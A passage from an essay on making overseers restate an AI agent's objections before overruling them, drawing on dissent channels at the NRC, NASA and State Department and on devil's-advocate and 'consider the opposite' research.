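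An organisation can also summarise an objection faithfully and then fail to answer it. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) restates each of a dissenter's points about an inspection report before ruling on it. One point was that the inspectors had reported that a department at the plant shared an "organizational alignment problem" without saying who had identified it. The panel reread the passage, which described how the plant's operator had checked nearly every department, inferred that the operator had found the problem, and ruled the point "unsubstantiated".

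The panel had restated the point accurately. But the dissenter complained that a fact was missing, and the panel replied by working out what the fact probably was. Strictly, the dissenter was right, since the panel would not have needed to infer something the inspectors had written down. The matter was small, and the panel may reasonably have thought the answer was clear enough from context.

The engineer could do the same thing by correctly writing that nobody has ever restored from the backup, then justifying her decision to proceed by saying that the backup finished at two in the morning. A certifier that looked only at the restatement would approve it. Asking the certifier to judge her reason as well would catch the mistake, but it would also turn a check on her understanding into a second opinion on the migration. The colleague who samples the log later is better placed to check whether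 the reasons answer the objections, because by then nobody can use that check to block a decision.

### When the action comes before the answer

The Differing Professional Opinion programme at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies only after the agency has taken a position, so the answer to a dissent can come too late to matter. *NRC's Decision Making*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, describes a reactor with a badly damaged emergency diesel generator. The reactor's licence let it run for up to ten days with one such generator out of service. The owner asked for 21 days, and then for 62. The NRC agreed, and one or more of its staff filed dissents.

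Even if the agency had met its later goal of 135 business days, the 62 days would have run out months before it answered. Such a dissent can change how the agency handles the next request, but it can't prevent the action it was about.

The NRC has another process, called non-concurrence, for objections to documents that are still in draft. Its timing is closer to that of the restatement rule, because the objection arrives while the manager can still change course. Harrison (2018) explained in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the NRC, that a manager could sign the document before staff had finished evaluating the objection if there was a "compelling reason". Harrison recommended requiring managers to coordinate first with the office that ran the process. A similar exception for an AI's objection would cover an engineer who is repairing a live fault and can't spare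 ten minutes. Telling someone else that she is using the exception would take her a few seconds and would discourage her from treating ordinary time pressure as an emergency.

### NASA's joint statement

NASA has the dissenter and the other side describe the dispute together. Under its requirements for managing space flight projects, a team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or raise a Formal Dissent, which goes to the next level of management. When time permits, the two sides first write a joint document that gives the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and likely effects, and their recommendations. A representative of each side must approve it. In urgent cases, they can present the same information orally and write it up afterwards.

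In the database example, such a document might begin with three agreed facts: last night's backup finished, nobody has restored from one of these backups, and the migration rewrites the tables as it runs. The agent would then recommend a two-hour trial restore. The engineer would reply that the hosting company copied the whole disk that afternoon.

This format would have exposed the engineer's mistake about the backup as soon as the two sides tried to agree on the facts. The agent would also have learned about the disk copy, which the restatement rule does not require the engineer to mention until she gives her reason for proceeding. The agent might then have withdrawn its objection.

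A joint document has the drawback of needing two signatures. This works at NASA because a higher-level manager settles the dispute, and the project manager may proceed at the project's own risk in the meantime. An engineer working alone with an agent may have nobody above her to ask, so requiring the agent's signature would give it the veto that the restatement rule is meant to avoid. Asking both sides to list the agreed facts, without requiring signatures, would keep much of the benefit.

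NASA launched the space shuttle *Discovery* in July 2006 despite a recorded dissent, although it had not yet adopted the current name for the process. At the review before the launch, the agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying because foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They objected mainly to the risk of losing the vehicle, and did not appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

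*Discovery* landed safely, but that does not settle whether Griffin was right to overrule Scolese and O'Connor, just as a successful migration would not settle whether the engineer should have tested the backup. The record distinguished the risk to the shuttle from the risk to the crew, which a hasty summary would have merged, so Griffin could answer the objection they had made without having to defend a willingness to risk seven lives.

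A joint statement suits disputes in which both sides can check the facts, but it is less useful when they disagree about priorities. Flying reported that more than 280 current and former NASA employees and outside experts had joined a formal dissent against budget cuts, possible job losses and weaker safety procedures, and had complained of a "culture of fear". They addressed it directly to the agency's interim administrator because, they said, the problems affected the whole agency and not one project. It worked more like an open letter than a technical dispute passed up the hierarchy.

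### The State Department's reply

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for staff who disagreed with foreign policy and could not get their views considered through the usual channels. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the Secretary of State. Under the department's manual, that office acknowledges a message within two working days, passes it to the Secretary and other senior officials, and replies substantively, normally within 30 to 60 working days.

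A reply can be substantive without restating the dissent. In 2016, 51 officials used the State Department's Dissent Channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government. They could have received several pages on the merits of existing policy and learned the department's reasons without learning whether anyone had understood their own. In the engineer's log, giving a reason differs from restating the objection in the same way.

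The normal timetable is also too slow for some of the events that diplomats warn about. Twenty-three staff at the US embassy in Kabul sent a message on 13 July 2021 warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The Taliban took the city on 15 August, before the shorter of the two normal reply periods had ended.

Members of Congress later demanded to see the Kabul message. The department resisted for many months, arguing that staff would stop using the channel if outsiders could read what they wrote. It then let members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee view the message with the names removed. Staff still used the channel in early 2025, when hundreds signed a cable protesting the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency.

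The channels compare with the proposed rule as follows.

| | Who writes the statement that goes forward | Who approves the wording | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (2023 rules) | The review panel | The dissenter | 135 business days |
| NASA | Both sides together | Both sides | As urgency permits |
| State Department | The dissenter | Nobody | Normally 30 to 60 working days |
| Restatement rule | The overseer | A certifier, without a veto | About ten minutes |

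None of the three agencies requires the person overruling an objection to restate it on their own. NASA comes closest, because the manager's side has to approve a document that contains the dissenter's reasons.

### How well the channels work

Most of the evidence on performance comes from the NRC, which has reviewed its own programme many times. This evidence is much stronger on how dissenters feel than on whether the agency makes better decisions.

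Few people file differing professional opinions (DPOs). The NRC (2014) counted 28 in about ten years, while it made hundreds or thousands of decisions every year. It had decided 24 of the 28 but did not report how many it decided in the dissenter's favour. The 2002 reviewers recommended special awards for two of the 47 dissents they examined, because both had led to changed and better regulatory decisions. Two is a minimum, since the reviewers did not count successes systematically and the agency had already rewarded some other dissenters.

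For its 2014 assessment, the NRC also surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine felt management had heard their views. Eight felt understood and fairly treated, and seven thought the agency had fully considered their views and that the process had added value to the decision. These are good results for people who had challenged their employer, many presumably without success. But the survey left out everyone who had since resigned or retired, and the unhappiest dissenters may have been among them.

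The eight who felt understood are the closest thing to evidence that an agreed summary works. But they were rating the whole process, including the panel's expertise and independence, and no comparable group went through it without a summary. Even if the summary alone made them feel understood, the result would matter little for AI, because the engineer's restatement isn't meant to make the agent feel understood.

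Staff who had never filed were less sure of the programme. In the same assessment, 15% of NRC employees were unwilling to use it, 18% worried that using it could harm their careers, and another 46% were unsure whether it would. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* had already reported in 2000 that staff saw retaliation as a consequence of filing, and the 2002 reviewers heard the same from dissenters. The reviewers could not establish whether the fear was justified, but pointed out that it might keep people quiet either way.

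Renee Pedersen, who ran the NRC's dissent programmes for years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisals just before retiring in January 2018. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, presented it as proof that people at the agency were afraid to speak. Lochbaum, who was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, was hardly neutral, but Congress was concerned enough to require the NRC to report on how it was carrying out the resulting recommendations. *Stifling Dissent* (2020) also treats fear of retaliation as a problem at the State Department. When about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "get with the program or they can go".

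Delay is the other persistent complaint. Before 2002, the NRC aimed to finish the first stage of a review within 49 calendar days but repeatedly missed that goal. One dissenter told the reviewers that taking more than 60 days implied that the issue was unimportant. Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns about the two processes in 2018 and found that the agency's tracking data could confirm only those about delay, because the system held no data for testing the others.

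Harrison also found that dissenters mostly worried about whether the process was effective, while the managers who decided their cases mostly worried about how much time it took. Harrison called this difference the project's biggest challenge, because the agency had to improve the reviews while spending fewer hours on them. An engineer under a restatement rule would be in the managers' position, and nobody present would have the dissenter's reason to insist on thoroughness. Whoever designs the rule should expect pressure to make it shorter.

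The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has sped up its handling of dissents. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended faster reviews, more ways to settle a dissent without escalating it, and responses scaled to the safety significance of the issue. Congress had already told the agency to keep any delay caused by a dissent in proportion to the dissent's importance. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency then cut its target for resolving a dissent from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. It now ranks each dissent by safety significance, checks whether it has dealt with the issue before, and frees the staff who review it from other work. In two trials, the new procedure for draft documents took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past.

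Two trials can show that a faster review is possible, but not that it is as careful. The new goals also leave little time to discuss wording. The 2023 directive allowed the dissenter ten business days to comment on a summary, which would take up nearly all of the shortest target. If the NRC still agrees a summary with the dissenter in such cases, it has to do so much more quickly.

The records are also useful beyond the original decision, because outsiders can compare objections and answers across many cases and look for patterns that no single case would show. In September 2026 two senior members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC about its rewriting of dozens of safety regulations. In the letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they asked for every staff dissent on the changes and management's response to each. A log of an AI's objections,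 the overseer's restatements and her reasons would be useful in the same way after an accident, or to an auditor who wanted to know which objections a company routinely overrules.

### From ten dissents a year to thousands

The NRC handles about ten formal dissents a year, counting both processes, and until recently it could spend six months on one. An AI system can object thousands of times, whether or not each objection deserves attention. A company whose agents raised 50 objections each working day would receive about 12,500 a year. At three minutes each, restating them all would take around 625 hours, or roughly a third of an employee's working year. A large company may be able to spare that time, but whoever wrote the restatements would take less care over the fiftieth of the day than the first.

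NRC staff who file a dissent have to write it up, argue with their managers and perhaps risk a promotion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, on a dissent about the Columbia plant and another about the Cooper plant, praised dissenters who "put career(s) on the line". Most people accept these burdens only when they feel strongly, so a manager can reasonably take the filing itself as a sign that something may be wrong. An AI gives up nothing by objecting, so the overseer can't draw the same inference and has to judge the objection on its content and on how often similar objections have turned out to be right.

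The same career risk keeps valid objections from being heard. Harrison considered this one of the two failures the NRC most needed to avoid, along with hearing a valid objection and wrongly rejecting it. An AI agent has no career to protect, so it may raise doubts that a junior employee would keep to herself. This advantage could disappear if developers trained their models to object less because users found the objections tiresome.

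An organisation can handle a large number of objections by accepting fewer of them or by putting less effort into most of them. Harrison's review covers both approaches. The air traffic arm of the Federal Aviation Administration accepted formal objections only to management directives, and only for serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. The NRC's senior managers firmly opposed such limits and preferred to vary the effort depending on how important the issue was.

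The NRC's approach suits AI better. An agent that could object only to serious dangers would first have to judge which dangers were serious, and if it wrongly dismissed one, nobody would have a record of it. It is safer to let the agent object to anything, log every objection, and require the overseer to restate a small share of them. The overseer would have to restate the objection about the untested backup, but not a complaint about missing comments in the script.

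Somebody then has to decide which objections are important. The NRC asked dissenters to rate their own objections and could have a team of experts assess the same questions. An engineer in a hurry can't convene a team, and neither she nor the agent is a good judge, because the agent may rate too many of its objections as urgent and she has a reason to rate them all as trivial. The organisation could instead decide in advance which actions require a restatement when an agent objects to them, for example deleting data, moving money or changing a live system in a way that nobody can undo.

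Repeated objections also need a rule. The NRC does not reopen an issue it has already considered unless there is significant new information. An agent that objects to an untested backup before every migration would soon exhaust the engineer's patience, so it would be reasonable to let her earlier restatement and reason stand, but only if that reason still holds. The facts behind an identically worded objection can change: the hosting company had copied the disk last month, but may not have this month. The system can check by showing the engineer her earlier reason and asking her to confirm it.

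Harrison recorded broad agreement inside the NRC that the agency would keep its dissent programmes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. A company has no comparable duty to its database agent, so the restatement rule is worth the engineer's three minutes only if it improves her decisions. Dissent channels provide little evidence on whether it does, because nobody has compared the decisions managers make with and without them.

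## Do people decide better when someone is made to argue the other side?

A dissent channel is useful only if somebody disagrees. When nobody does, a group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal, whether or not they believe the argument. The name comes from the Catholic Church. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that from 1587 until 1983, one official argued for making a candidate a saint and the devil's advocate argued against it, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent.

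Researchers have run experiments on devil's advocates since the 1970s, comparing groups that have one with groups that don't. Nobody has made that comparison for dissent channels. The results are only indirect evidence about the restatement rule, because in nearly all of these experiments the decision-makers hear the opposing case from someone else, while the rule requires the engineer to put it into words herself.

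### Attacking a plan or proposing another

A devil's advocate at the engineer's company would look for faults in Friday's migration and press them. In a related method called dialectical inquiry, the critic also builds a full counter-plan on different assumptions, and the group debates the two plans. The engineer's plan assumes that a finished backup is a usable one. A counter-plan might assume the opposite and propose restoring the backup to a spare machine on Saturday and migrating on Sunday. Both methods aim to expose weak assumptions before the group commits, and dialectical inquiry also gives the group an alternative to choose.

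Cosier reviewed the early evidence on dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. He called the counter-plan, which only dialectical inquiry uses, the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suggested that groups might get the same benefit without it. Several field studies favoured dialectical inquiry, but other findings supported devil's advocacy.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared two methods of organised argument, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, with ordinary consensus, in which members talk until they agree. Their participants were MBA students working in groups on a business strategy problem. Groups using either method identified better assumptions and made better recommendations than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing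 to accept its decision, which may be one reason organisations don't use the other methods more.

A follow-up by Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with its members' individual work. Groups that argued did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not and apparently gained little from meeting.

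It is still unclear which of the two methods is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but the groups using it took longer. The evidence that both methods are better than no organised opposition looks more consistent. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods had outperformed approaches in which a group relies on experts and nobody argues.

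*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out a weakness in these experiments. A formal technique gives a discussion structure as well as opposition, and the structure alone might explain the improvement. The restatement rule could also help through structure alone, since an engineer who has to stop for three minutes and write two sentences may notice a problem unrelated to the agent's objection.

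The agent's warning about the backup resembles dialectical inquiry on a small scale, because it includes an alternative, the two-hour trial restore. Under the procedure outlined earlier, the engineer restates only the danger and the reason for it. The experiments had mixed results on how much a counter-plan adds, so they give little reason to make her restate the alternative too.

### Opponents who mean it

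Nemeth had doubted for years that pretended disagreement could substitute for real disagreement, and began testing this with three graduate students in 1998. In their first experiment, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favored an amount below $150,000.

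The researchers had scripted the messages each participant saw. Two of the other three members appeared to agree with her. The remaining member, B, either agreed too or argued for high compensation. When B argued for high compensation, B appeared to believe it in some groups, while in others participants knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

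Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position. Nemeth writes that they seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right all along.

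The advocate may have been unconvincing because nobody knew what B really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments in all four versions. In one, she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three, she was a devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with the position she argued, or knew that she agreed with it.

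Participants then suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and to more creative ones on a measure that combined quantity and quality. Results did not differ among the three devil's advocates. Even the advocate who believed her own argument, and whose group knew she did, did not match the sincere dissenter, though the only difference between them was that the advocate had been asked to argue.

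Both experiments tested how people think after hearing an opponent, and neither shows that sincere dissent leads to better decisions. The injury case had no correct award, and a group with a longer list of solutions may still pick a bad one.

Nemeth thinks people treat a role-player differently because they can't change the mind of someone who is acting. *Book Extract*, a Business Standard extract on contrarian teams, puts more of the blame on the advocates, who often give up too easily because they have little to gain from pressing an unpopular argument. It concludes that devil's advocacy works only if the advocate means it. The second experiment counts against that conclusion, since one advocate did mean it and the script kept her from giving up. What listeners knew about the assignment seems to have mattered more.

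In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option or disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. People tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. The researchers identified confidence as an important link, presumably because people who are less sure of a choice look harder for reasons against it.

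Real and assigned opposition can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups often put more money into a losing choice, but they tended to do so less when their members disagreed and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role made existing disagreement harder to dismiss. The restatement rule would serve a similar purpose, since it applies only after the agent has objected.

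### How a wrong objection can help

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that scored decisions against a correct answer. They used a "hidden profile", a task in which group members each know different facts and can identify the best option only by combining them. The engineer and her agent are in a similar position. The agent knows that nobody has restored a backup, and the engineer knows about the hosting company's disk copy.

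In the experiment, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. The researchers assigned people to groups based on which candidate each person preferred beforehand.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
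| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

A dissenter who favoured the best candidate helped most, but groups also did better when their members favoured different wrong candidates. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in unanimous groups, and talked for about 70% longer. Members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts and simply compared preferences, then chose the candidate they all liked. The statistical analysis suggests that disagreement helped by getting groups to talk more about the best candidate, even when nobody had favoured that candidate at first.

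An earlier experiment found no such benefit. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus, who devised the hidden-profile task, reported that 12% of the groups they had set up to disagree chose correctly, compared with 24% of those set up to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the set-up failed, citing a calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups held the intended mix of opinions.

The 2006 result is encouraging for an overseer who receives imperfect objections. If the agent is wrong about the backup, checking it might still reveal that the spare disk is nearly full. But a hidden profile is a favourable test for dissent because the obvious choice is wrong by design, so unsettling a group that has agreed on it can only help. The experiment had no groups that agreed on the right candidate and then met a mistaken dissenter, so it could not measure how often such a dissenter talks a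 group out of a correct choice. An engineer needs to know that too, because her plan will often be sound.

The benefit also came from exchanging facts, which is another reason to borrow NASA's idea and have the engineer and the agent list the facts they agree on before she restates the agent's objection.

### Red teams

A red team is a group whose job is to attack its own side's plans or defences. Nemeth describes it as a pumped-up devil's advocate, in which teams compete and try to defeat one another. Competing gives a team a reason to press its case, which addresses one weakness of a lone advocate. The other weakness remains, because everyone still knows that somebody assigned the argument.

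The best-known standing example is a small review department in Israeli military intelligence, whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessments. Military intelligence set it up after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in October 1973, when its analysts had judged war unlikely. The department still existed when Hamas's attack also surprised Israel in October 2023.

That failure does not prove the department useless, because successes are harder to see. If a contrary paper leads commanders to strengthen a border and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the paper prevented the attack or was mistaken. The Church's experience is just as hard to interpret. Its devil's advocate existed for almost four centuries, but was only one of several checks in a process that could take centuries. After abolishing the traditional post, the Church invited a sincere opponent, the journalist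 Christopher Hitchens, to argue against Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. It judged his argument irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny, but the Church held no inquiry without him that could serve as a comparison.

Red teams have the advantage that they can test a plan as well as argue about it, and the result of a test doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. If a colleague tries to restore the engineer's backup and the restore fails, the failure counts whether or not the colleague expected it. When a test is easy to run, it is better than any form of debate, and the agent was asking for such a test.

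### Language models as devil's advocates

People often dislike playing devil's advocate. Han and Martelaro (2026) note in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* that advocates struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and that colleagues may come to resent them. Giving the job to a language model avoids both problems. Chiang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with groups predicting risks, and Han and Martelaro summarise the result as an improvement in decisions "under the right conditions". Three experiments from 2026 help clarify what those conditions might be.

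The first study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), looked at groups in which some members have power over others. The researchers assigned 96 people in South Korea to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards the bold one.

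Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a model posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the others, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this.

The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for the juniors, who rated the overall experience at 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI. Juniors who had the private channel, which the researchers had designed to protect them, rated the experience at only 2.92, and their sense that they could speak safely fell from 4.25 to 3.17. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors should have given way.

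The private channel is more informative about the restatement rule. Some of the messages the seniors read expressed a real person's sincere disagreement but appeared under the AI's name. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said afterwards. Another said the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. With only twelve juniors in each version, the ratings are imprecise. Still, the interviews show how an overseer could dismiss a sound objection because of where it came from. A required restatement would at least make it harder to dismiss the objection without reading it.

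Han and Martelaro compared hearing the opposing case with working it out alone. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems to their city. After a first draft, 15 students just reviewed their work, 15 followed written steps for thinking through how different groups of people might object, and 15 received specific objections from a deliberately blunt AI agent. All of them then revised their designs.

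| | Reviewed alone | Followed written steps | Heard AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited, on average | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added, on average | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (out of 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students who worked out the objections themselves reported reconsidering as much as those who heard them from the agent. But they added significantly fewer new ideas than students who reviewed their work alone, and three of them neither added nor revised anything. One said it would take a day or two to know what the conflicts between residents looked like. The agent's objections were easier to act on because they were specific. When it objected that elderly residents might not use a smartphone, a student changed a chatbot that answered every question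 into one that passed callers to the city's call centre.

Nobody scored the finished designs for quality, so the extra editing may not have improved them. The agent also invented its objections, so it could describe what an elderly resident might say but not how many residents would say it. Han and Martelaro warn that designers may treat an idea as tested because it has held up in an argument with a machine.

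Only the third experiment measured whether people got the answer right. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. Each of the three candidates had ten ratings. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings, and the other two had three each. All group members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others could not.

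Some groups had no help. In the rest, a model followed the discussion and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. As devil's advocate, it named a rival candidate and gave reasons for choosing them, so its role was closer to dialectical inquiry. It had no access to the ratings or the answer. It addressed the whole group in one version and wrote to each member privately in the other.

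Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate unanimously. With either version of the AI, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), even though the model had less information about the candidates than the people it was helping.

The devil's advocate's share of the gain is unknown, because the same model also summarised and prompted. About 76% of participants saw a devil's advocate message in the shared version and 56% in the private one, yet the two versions did equally well. This is only weak evidence that the role was not decisive, because the versions also differed in other ways. The scoring may also have overstated the AI's benefit. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for someone, so part of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment.

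The groups also had real disagreement from the start, because each member's information favoured a different candidate. An engineer working alone with an agent has no colleagues to disagree with. The experiment shows that a model can help people combine what they know, but not that it can change the mind of a single person who has already decided.

### Objections made to order

An AI agent can object because it has found a problem, or because its instructions tell it to argue against every plan. If an agent objects that a backup is untested, for example, the difference is whether it would have stayed silent if someone had tested the backup. We can draw this distinction without settling whether a language model can hold beliefs.

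The difference affects how much the engineer can learn from the objection. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 migrations have a serious fault, and that the agent objects to 90 of those and to 45 of the 900 sound ones. When it objects, the chance of a serious fault is 90 in 135, or 67%. If it objects to every migration, the chance stays at 10%, so the engineer can learn only from what the agent says in its objection. These figures are invented, but a company could measure the real ones by giving its agent pairs of plans that are identical except for the fault.

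Nemeth's experiments suggest another drawback. An engineer who knows that her agent argues with everything may treat its warning as a performance and spend her effort defending her plan, which she can do in the line where she states her reason for proceeding. If people respond to a machine's role-playing as they do to a person's, which nobody has tested directly, requiring her to restate objections the agent was told to make could leave her more confident in a bad plan.

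The restatement rule should therefore apply only to objections based on something the agent has found. A company that also wants a devil's advocate can ask a second model to argue the other side, label the result as an exercise, and let the engineer read it without restating it. Both assigned arguments and real objections must be labeled accurately. Presenting an assigned argument as a sincere warning might make it more effective for a while, but engineers who found out would have reason to doubt the real warnings too.

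Restating an objection, even a sincere one, is different from what the participants in these experiments did. In Nemeth's first study, the researchers separated people's own thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said. "We have a backup, but nobody has restored from it" would have counted as a paraphrase. The rule guarantees that the engineer writes a paraphrase, but the benefit of sincere dissent was in the thoughts people added themselves. For example, the engineer might ask whether the disk copy finished before the last orders came in.

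Han and Martelaro's written steps are closer to the rule, because those students had to construct the opposing case themselves. The engineer's task is easier, since the agent has already given her a specific danger and a reason for it. She would have a concrete objection, which helped one group of students, and would put in some of the effort that the other group did. A direct test would give two groups of overseers the same mix of sound and unsound objections and require only one group to restate them.

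## Does stating the opposing case improve judgment, or only shift belief?

The restatement rule could lead engineers to overrule their agents less often, either because the engineers get better at recognising sound objections or because writing an objection down makes it more convincing, whether or not it is right.

Psychologists have mostly studied these effects separately. In research on "considering the opposite", they test whether people judge evidence better after thinking about why they might be wrong, while in research on self-persuasion they test whether producing arguments for a position leads people to believe it. The rule is meant to improve the engineer's judgment, but writing out a case she disagrees with could also lead her to persuade herself of it.

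### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that people make many errors of judgment because they fail to consider that their current belief might be false. They ran one experiment on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues, and another on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

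This supports giving the overseer a specific task. A pop-up with the text "Please consider this objection carefully" resembles the instruction to be fair, and would probably achieve less. But Lord and colleagues measured bias, and someone can weigh the evidence on both sides of a social issue evenly and still draw a false conclusion.

Other researchers have used questions with known answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. They had participants list reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one. Techniques of this kind have reduced overconfidence, which is useful even when people get no more answers right. If the engineer is 95% sure that the backup works, she will probably skip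 the test. If she is only 70% sure, she may think the test is worth two hours.

Asking people to list what they don't know may work better. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) had people do this before saying how confident they were. It reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative answer. It also lowered confidence selectively, in areas where people had been overconfident, which is closer to better judgment than a general drop in confidence would be. The agent's objection already points to something unknown, since nobody has found out whether the backup can be restored. Restating it might bring some of the same benefit. An objection that the migration breaks a contract would be less likely to help in this way, because it asserts a fact.

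Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether considering the opposite makes people more accurate as well as less confident. They asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events twice. About half simply guessed again. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again on that basis. The researchers then averaged each student's two guesses.

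Among students who had considered the opposite, the average of their two guesses was 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the first guess, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.53, where d is a difference in standard deviations). The gain was 0.3 points for those who simply guessed again. Of the 50 students who considered the opposite, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

The gain came from averaging each student's two guesses. On their own, the new guesses were not reliably better than the old ones. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and a student guesses first 1810 and then 1780. Her average is 1795, which is five years off instead of ten. More generally, the average is better than the first guess whenever the second guess is closer to the true value, or misses in the other direction by less than three times as much.

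The engineer has nothing to average, because she either runs the migration on Friday evening or doesn't. The trial restore is a partial compromise, but many objections don't allow one. Herzog and Hertwig also found that averaging a student's guess with another student's improved accuracy by 7.1 points, nearly twice as much as averaging it with the student's own second guess. The engineer already has a second opinion from the agent. The experiment gives her a reason to consider that opinion, but little evidence about whether she should write it out.

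Even the 4.1-point gain is disputed. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* (2013), White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and found that the advantage of considering the opposite depended on the measure of accuracy. Students who guess again without considering the opposite can repeat their first answer, which leaves the average unchanged. The advantage disappeared on measures unrelated to how often students repeated their answers. White and Antonakis suggest that people may have some sense of when they can't improve on an answer, and that in those cases they change it only if someone tells them to.

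*Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* tested a related technique, in which people made their second estimate from the point of view of someone they often disagree with. Across five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults, averaging the two estimates was more accurate than averaging two ordinary guesses. Critics then reanalysed the data with a different statistical model and found no improvement.

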